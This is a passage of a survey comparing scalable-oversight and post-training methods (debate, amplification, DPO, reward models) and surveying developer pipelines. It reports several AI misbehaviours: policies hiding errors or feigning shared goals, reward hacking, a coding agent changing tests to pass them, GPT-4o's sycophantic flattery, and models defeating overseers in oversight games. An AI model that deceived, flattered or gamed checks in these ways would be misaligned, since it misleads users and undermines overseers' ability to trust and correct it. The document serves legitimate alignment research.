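- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that pursues that objective, and not some other goal that happened to lead to the same behaviour?
- Training competitiveness: could a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the method without losing that lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the jobs for which people want advanced AI?

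Outer alignment has failed if a policy aims to please the hurried economist and so learns to hide errors on page 60. A policy that only seems to share the economist's aims while it pursues something else is a failure of inner alignment. The two questions about competitiveness are needed because building nothing would be quite safe but wouldn't help anyone.

| | Imitative amplification | Recursive reward modelling | Debate |
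|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether a huge tree of people consulting each other would give good answers | Very uncertain, because the tree also contains trained models | Depends on whether honesty is the best way to win |
| Inner alignment | Depends on whether the overseer can detect deception | Similar, but harder if reward modelling makes deception more likely | Depends on whether debaters can expose deception in each other |
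| Training competitiveness | Probably good for intellectual work, not for fine movements | Helped by needing only feedback, not demonstrations | Self-play has worked well in games, but human judges limit the data |
| Performance competitiveness | Good if people can split every hard task | Possibly better, since models can have ideas no person would | Strong in theory |

Hubinger also considers a version of amplification in which the model learns to win the team's approval instead of copying the team's answers. This might make the model more capable, because people can recognise good ideas that they would never have had themselves. But the model might also learn to produce bad ideas that sound convincing, and if their flaws took years to appear, the method would look better than it was.

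Debate's theoretical strength comes from a proof that debate with cross-examination can settle problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. According to Hubinger, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach only NP, but he doubts the difference matters much in practice. Irving and colleagues had rated amplification equal to the original form of debate, so debate's advantage depends on which versions one compares.

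Hubinger doesn't rank the proposals, and most of the verdicts are conditions that need testing. Later experiments bear on several of them. Policies trained against reward models and AI judges did learn to game approval. Kenton and colleagues' critics won almost every debate until their word count was limited, so whether honest debaters win depends on the rules. In some experiments, accuracy fell as questions were nested more deeply, which casts some doubt on amplification's performance, though many of these experiments used old models. Inner alignment remains almost untested. Hubinger's version of debate gives the debaters tools for inspecting each other's internal workings, but none of the debate training experiments included such tools.

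Hubinger's comparison is also harder to interpret because he paired every proposal with some way of checking for hidden goals, and these checks differ. His judgement of a proposal's inner alignment is therefore partly a judgement of the added check. He does not cover preference optimisation, since DPO came three years later.

### Sandwiching a model between novices and experts

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed practising on tasks where a model already has the potential to do better than the people supervising it. GPT-3 had been trained on enough medical text that it could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated the strangers. The challenge was to get it to give the better advice. Cotra agreed with a commenter that experts should not contribute to the training, even by providing data. Otherwise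 a developer could fine-tune the model on doctors' answers, which would not teach anyone how to supervise a model that knows more than any doctor.

This was the origin of sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues turned into a procedure with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it is reliable. Experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' findings to improve the method and start again. The goal is a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to serve as the expert when the system is superhuman.

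The design can be used with any method because it specifies only who supervises and who checks the results. The non-experts could label preference pairs for DPO, train a reward model, judge debates or split questions into easier ones.

In the first experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions with only conversation with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant to help them. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, where people had only five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words.

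| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the reading questions, people using the model closed 63 per cent of the gap between people alone and experts, but only 37 per cent of the gap between the model alone and experts. Because the result depends on the baseline, a study that compares methods has to choose its baseline in advance.

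Each figure for people comes from four participants, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one person per task who could outperform the model without help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to judge for themselves whether their approach was working. They would have found that hard, because when their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time on the exam questions and 88 per cent on the reading questions.

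Sandwiching can favour some methods over others. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that judges who can't see a story are commonly used to stand in for non-experts, but the judging studies suggest that this setting favours debate. A time limit would favour any method that reduces how much judges have to read.

The methods also differ in how hard they test the overseer. Bowman and colleagues note that debate rewards a model for misleading arguments, so even a normally helpful model gives the non-experts a realistic challenge. In amplification, a helpful model would answer the subquestions as well as it could. Amplification might then look safer than debate only because its overseer saw no deliberately misleading answers. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to test every method with a model that sometimes tries to mislead.

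### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy, the usual measure in debate experiments, is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. Their main example is a method they call OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered more than 90 per cent of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score very well on accuracy. But it provides no oversight, because the judge would also believe the model if it lied.

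Their alternative is the agent score difference. The experimenter runs the method twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let $p_{\text{true}}$ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. Then

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

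If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. The measure also removes the need to decide how often a consultant should lie, which had made consultancy a disputed baseline. Applied to debate, it gives a numerical answer to a question close to Hubinger's outer alignment question.

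The team tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 did the arguing, and some of the Claude models had a calculator. The results use a squared-error version of the measure, which runs from −2 to 2:

| Method | What it stands for | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
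| Judge answers without help | Supervised learning | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | RLHF | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but it beat an unaided judge by less than 0.2. Consultancy scored far lower, apparently because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Changing the number of debate turns made no significant difference.

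Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also checked whether honesty gained a larger advantage as the arguing models became better at persuading the judge. Under debate it did, with fitted slopes of 0.7 to 2.0, which they take as a hopeful sign for more capable models. But the slope was steeper, at 12.1, when the judge read a single argument. The slopes for the four versions of consultancy ranged from −7.2 to 6.8. Each line was fitted to so few models that these trends can't establish which method will work best as models become more capable.

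The measure is fairer than judge accuracy, but the table is a weak test of RLHF. It represents RLHF with a judge reading one argument, which leaves out the reward model, the KL penalty and the training, during which reward hacking develops. The score is also an average, so a method that rewards honesty on most questions could still reward one disastrous lie. The researchers suggest looking at the worst cases in future work. The table omits amplification, whose imitative form would be awkward to add because it trains a model to match the answers of a human working with copies of the model, not to persuade a judge.

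### Ratings for overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game and borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. Each model has one rating as an overseer, $E_G$, and another as the player that tries to defeat oversight, $E_H$. The overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. The team estimated these ratings for debate and three other games, which involved identifying a hidden opponent in a group, spotting malicious code and containing an AI in a simulated crisis. They plotted the ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences.

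In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the right answer. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The second finding is probably because one model plays both debaters, so greater capability helps the honest side as much as the dishonest one. In the malicious code game, greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

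From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was 400 points more capable:

| Game | Estimated success | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Hidden opponent | 13.5% | Near zero |
| Malicious code | 10.0% | Near zero |
| Simulated crisis | 9.4% | Near zero |

Debate had the highest success rate, and Elasky and colleagues cite the result that way, but a debate judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Debate covers only about 3 per cent of the distance from guessing to perfect judgement. Adjusting for guessing in this way moves debate from first place to last. Neither ranking means much, because the games are different tasks and their rules make some harder for the overseer than others.

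Success generally falls as the gap grows, and debate levels off near 50 per cent. The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377 and no pair was more than 274 points apart.

The study is more useful for deciding when to split oversight into several small steps, which also matters for amplification and recursive reward modelling. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose both ratings rise point for point with general ability, and the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. If overseer and overseen are evenly matched at equal ability, a single step has a 9 per cent chance of success, and two steps of 200 points have a 6 per cent chance. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the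 chance is 50 per cent with one step and 58 per cent with two. Small steps therefore help when the task favours the overseer and hurt otherwise. The calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold in practice.

### What a fair trial would need

Only Hubinger's analysis covers both debate and amplification, and it contains no measurements. The three experimental studies left out preference optimisation and amplification, and none of them trained a policy. Combining results from separate studies doesn't fill the gap. Elasky and colleagues say differences in rules, tasks and judges make even the debate experiments hard to compare. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, report the same difficulty with evaluations of AI agents.

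A fair comparison would give every method the same starting model, tasks and pool of judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. A weaker judge consults expert models that either argue for fixed, opposing answers or work together to settle their disagreement, so the comparison focuses on the rules of the exchange.

Equal budgets are harder to arrange, because methods differ in how much human time and computing power each label takes. Suppose the economist has 1,000 hours, and needs ten hours to compare two long reports properly but half an hour to judge a debate about them. In that time the economist could make 100 careful comparisons or judge 2,000 debates, which also use computing power. The larger set is better if the mistakes in the quick verdicts are mostly random, but worse if debaters can learn to cause them.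 The trial would therefore have to limit human time and computation separately, and training would have to run long enough for any exploitable mistakes to show.

A trial comparing these methods would also have to limit tuning. PPO's results on code depended so heavily on its settings that a team could easily make its favourite method win by tuning it more than the others. Michael expects that debate would need as much investment as developers have already put into RLHF before it could compete. If that's right, a trial that gave each method the same small budget would favour the established one. Running the trial at several budgets would show which methods were still improving when each budget ran out.

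The trial should score the policy that a developer without an answer key would have kept, not the best one that appeared during training. Experts would do the scoring, as in sandwiching, so the trial could include tasks like the hundred-page report. The results should also include an unaided judge and a judge who simply trusts the model.

Because the methods can be combined, the trial could vary the learning rule and the source of judgements separately. Pairing two rules (DPO and reward modelling) with four sources (an unaided judge, a judge with trained helpers, a judge who reads debates and an amplified team) gives eight combinations. Running each combination three times at each of three sizes of gap between judge and policy would take 72 training runs, whereas Kenton and colleagues' main comparison used eight.

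## Which methods developers use and what happened in use

Most experiments test one training method at a time, but developers use several in one pipeline. They usually start with imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce good example responses. After that, different developers use different combinations of preference optimisation, AI judges, reward models and rewards from programs that check the model's answers.

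### Three open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so outsiders can check in detail how they were trained. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length before answering, using imitation first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

In the DPO stage, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response to each of 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, wrote the rejected one. The team assumed that the larger model had done better, rather than having people or an AI judge compare the responses. They filtered the preferred responses but not the rejected ones, because a mistake in a rejected response may make the contrast more useful. They also tuned the amount of data because they found that stopping early was important. This fits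 the earlier finding that DPO policies can peak partway through their data and then get worse.

The reinforcement learning stage used a version of GRPO and about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked mathematical answers, ran tests on code and verified that responses followed precise instructions. For general chat, Qwen3 32B gave each response a score between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Chat made up about a fifth of the prompts, so most of the rewards came from programs. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and report that this didn't cause overoptimisation, but their result is only weak evidence that a developer could drop it when a learned judge supplies most of the rewards.

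The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been warier of learned rewards. For R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from January 2025, it rewarded only correct answers and the right format. It avoided a neural reward model because one might suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, a reason quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek also gave up on scoring individual reasoning steps because it found them hard to define and check, and it expected the policy to hack any model that scored them.

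The finished version of R1 used reward models for general requests. DeepSeek explains in its 2025 *Nature* article that it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, a form of early stopping, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

By 2026 DeepSeek had replaced conventional reward models with a judge that assesses responses against written criteria. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, using imitation and then GRPO. It then merges more than ten of them into one model, which writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities the relevant specialists assign to each token.

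DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust, but a policy that judges its own outputs may miss the mistakes it typically makes. Plesner and colleagues found that one small policy got worse when its own starting model was the judge. DeepSeek's judge keeps learning during training, which may help, but the judge and policy could also come to miss the same mistakes.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, uses a similar form of self-judgement. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compares pairs of its own responses to open-ended requests, using criteria that express the developer's values, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular tasks. Moonshot also keeps training the judge on problems with checkable answers, hoping to improve its judgement on other tasks. But skill at marking algebra may not carry over to judging poems.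 One could test this by comparing the judge with one that skipped the extra training.

Moonshot later extended AI judges to coding and search agents, adding the judges' scores to the program-checked rewards. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says the judges used several sets of criteria so that the policy couldn't adapt to just one. It also reports that models trained under rigid limits on response length often failed to benefit when they were later allowed to write more. Moonshot therefore alternated between training with and without a limit, which shortened responses by 25 to 30 per cent with little effect on performance. Its next model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), again relied heavily on reinforcement learning, for general tasks as well as coding and agents.

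| Model | DPO stage | Judge for open-ended tasks | Tasks with program-checked rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Yes, on 200,000 pairs | A separate language model | Mathematics, code, precise instructions |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No | The policy, using written criteria | Tasks that are easy to verify |
| Kimi K2 | No | The policy, comparing pairs of its own responses | Mathematics, logic, code, precise instructions |

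None of the three trained a conventional reward model on human comparisons for these open-ended tasks. But Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using one alongside fixed rules and a model that compared responses with reference answers.

The move to judges that write out an assessment is fairly recent. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in 2024 that reward models ranked responses much better than general language models did, and that they cost far less to run because they produce only a score. Judges have since become better at reasoning. Liu and colleagues' experiments give one reason to use reasoning judges despite the higher cost, since policies trained against score-only judges consistently learned to exploit them.

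The reports can't show how much each choice contributed. DeepSeek-V4 has a different architecture from its predecessor and a new way of merging skills, so its benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of the new judge. The developers were also trying to build a good model rather than compare methods, so they had no reason to train an expensive second version with a method they expected to do worse.

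### What the stages cost

Training the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. At \$2 per GPU-hour, that comes to \$2.75 million. Everything after pretraining, including repeated runs and evaluations, took about nine of those days. The team then continued the reinforcement learning for another three weeks to produce an improved version, Olmo 3.1.

The figures in the report allow a rough comparison of the stages:

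| Stage | Computing used | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, four learning rates | 1,024 GPUs for 36 hours | 36,900 | $74,000 |
| DPO, one job | 64 GPUs for up to 18 hours | 1,150 | $2,300 |
| Extra reinforcement learning | 224 GPUs for 21 days | 112,900 | $226,000 |

The extra reinforcement learning used about 100 times as much GPU time as one DPO job, so a DPO stage adds little compute to a pipeline that already includes reinforcement learning. This isn't a fixed ratio between the methods, because the team ran several DPO jobs to find a good learning rate and could have stopped the reinforcement learning sooner.

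Most of the difference comes from generating text. The Olmo policy wrote responses averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and some reached 32,000. In a typical run, each training step took about 1,000 seconds, and only 125 of those were spent updating the model. Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them. DPO doesn't generate text during training. Developers may need to generate responses to prepare its pairs, but they can do this once and reuse the pairs. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) also rates DPO as about as simple to implement as imitation.

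Human labelling also used to be a major expense. Meta collected over a million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, whereas the 200,000 pairs for Olmo's reasoning model used no human comparisons. DeepSeek says its new judge needs only a small set of human annotations. Someone still has to write the criteria and check the results, but developers rarely publish the hours this takes. The Olmo report names 30 core contributors without saying how much time they spent on each stage. Its \$2.75 million cost figure covers only computing and leaves out salaries and most of the experiments behind the recipe.

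DeepSeek's figures have similar gaps. The company put the computing cost of turning its V3 base model into R1 at about \$294,000, compared with \$5.6 million for training V3. Lambert estimated in 2024 that most leading laboratories gave post-training teams about half as much computing power as they gave pretraining teams. If so, final training runs are only part of what these laboratories spend on post-training.

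### Why DPO and reinforcement learning appear together

DPO can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward, so a problem it almost never solves is nearly useless for training. If the model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, a group of eight responses has only a 15 per cent chance of including a success. If DPO first raises the success rate to 10 per cent, that chance rises to 57 per cent. Ettinger and colleagues report that DPO improved their model beyond what imitation alone had achieved and made the reinforcement learning more effective.

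The stages can also teach different things. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the team chose DPO pairs that encouraged short responses and included multi-turn conversations. Reinforcement learning then improved skills such as mathematics while the responses stayed short. Preference pairs are convenient for teaching a style that people can recognise but would struggle to define in code.

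DeepSeek and Moonshot managed without DPO, so it isn't essential. Its popularity also reflects which tools were available. In 2024 Lambert reported that some prominent colleagues considered the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken, while one popular library already offered seven versions of the DPO loss. A small team might reasonably have chosen DPO because they could get it to work, even if they expected reinforcement learning to produce a better model. Adoption is good evidence that a method is practical, but weaker evidence that it gives the best results.

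### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write at length about how they test their models but say much less about how they train them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) names both RLHF and RLAIF. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) mentions reward modelling, verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

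These documents confirm that learned judgements still help to train leading models. They don't show how many labels the developers collected, how much weight each reward received, how many people worked on them or whether the developers used DPO. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a closed model behaves better because of its training method, its data or more computing power.

### Debate and amplification outside the laboratory

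The Olmo, DeepSeek and Kimi pipelines include neither debate nor repeated rounds of amplification. The closed developers' brief descriptions don't mention these methods either, but they leave out so much that this is only weak evidence that the developers don't use them. When Kimi K2 judges its own work, it compares two responses, which may look like debate, but no opponent earns a reward for exposing errors.

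One part of recursive reward modelling, using models to help people evaluate responses, has come closer to everyday use. When OpenAI published its work on code critics in 2024, it announced that it was starting to integrate similar models into its labelling process to help the people who evaluate ChatGPT's responses. Recursive reward modelling would repeat this on increasingly hard tasks.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect developers to use today's models to provide the rewards for training the next generation. A single attempt at a long agent task can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person could read in time to provide a reward. The team wants to use debate to make the models' judgements more accurate. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules when something went wrong.

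Kenton and colleagues' main safety argument is that a critic could keep training from accidentally rewarding bad behaviour. For example, a coding agent might learn to pass a test by changing the test. If training keeps rewarding this, the agent could learn a more general habit of ignoring what its users intended. If a critic exposed the trick, the agent would no longer be rewarded for it. They also suggest occasionally running a full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour, if the models have already had debate training. For now they plan more research on tasks without checkable answers and on the tricks critics use, and don't commit to training a product this way.

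The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funds and carries out research but doesn't develop leading models. Its alignment team announced in 2025 that it would begin with scalable oversight as a way to train honest systems, and its researchers wrote the debate safety case. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) also lists scalable oversight among the problems the company wants researchers to work on, so both organisations treat the methods as unfinished research.

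### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

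A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 20 per cent, the honest response scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.58. At 40 per cent, the flattering one scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58. The ranking changes at a weight of about 29 per cent. Above that, a developer watching only the combined reward would see it rise as the model became more flattering.

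OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as its reward. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

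The flattery incident at OpenAI is evidence of reward hacking outside the laboratory, but it doesn't count specifically against reinforcement learning. A model trained with DPO on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could also have learned to flatter. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and nobody outside the company could retrain it without the new signal to isolate that signal's effect. The public heard about this failure because users could see it, whereas errors that a model hid on page 60 of a report might draw no complaints.

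### Sycophancy from ordinary preference pairs

Olmo's published checkpoints let researchers trace a similar problem to a particular training stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

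As the title indicates, the habit of agreeing with users can spread through pairs that have nothing to do with it. This may happen because DPO learns every consistent difference between the preferred and rejected responses. If the larger model is both more capable and more agreeable, the policy may pick up both traits. Rewards for correct mathematics or working code would then do little to reduce the agreeableness, because they don't measure it.

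This version's DPO data included 125,000 pairs labelled by model size and another 125,000 judged by a GPT model. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the size-labelled pairs alone. The size labels were the cheapest, however, and may still have been worth using for the skills they taught. These results are stronger evidence about what causes sycophancy than the GPT-4o incident, because the researchers could compare the model before and after one stage and then change that stage's data.

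### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour to carry over to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is different from acting.

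Training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test might have chosen the least useful training.

Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training material can generalise well, because Lindsey was describing what often happens in practice.

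Both accounts come from the company that trains the models, and neither compares DPO, reward modelling, debate and amplification. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that such a comparison should use the same training situations for every method and test the models in very different ones. Otherwise, a method could score best just because its training examples resembled the test.
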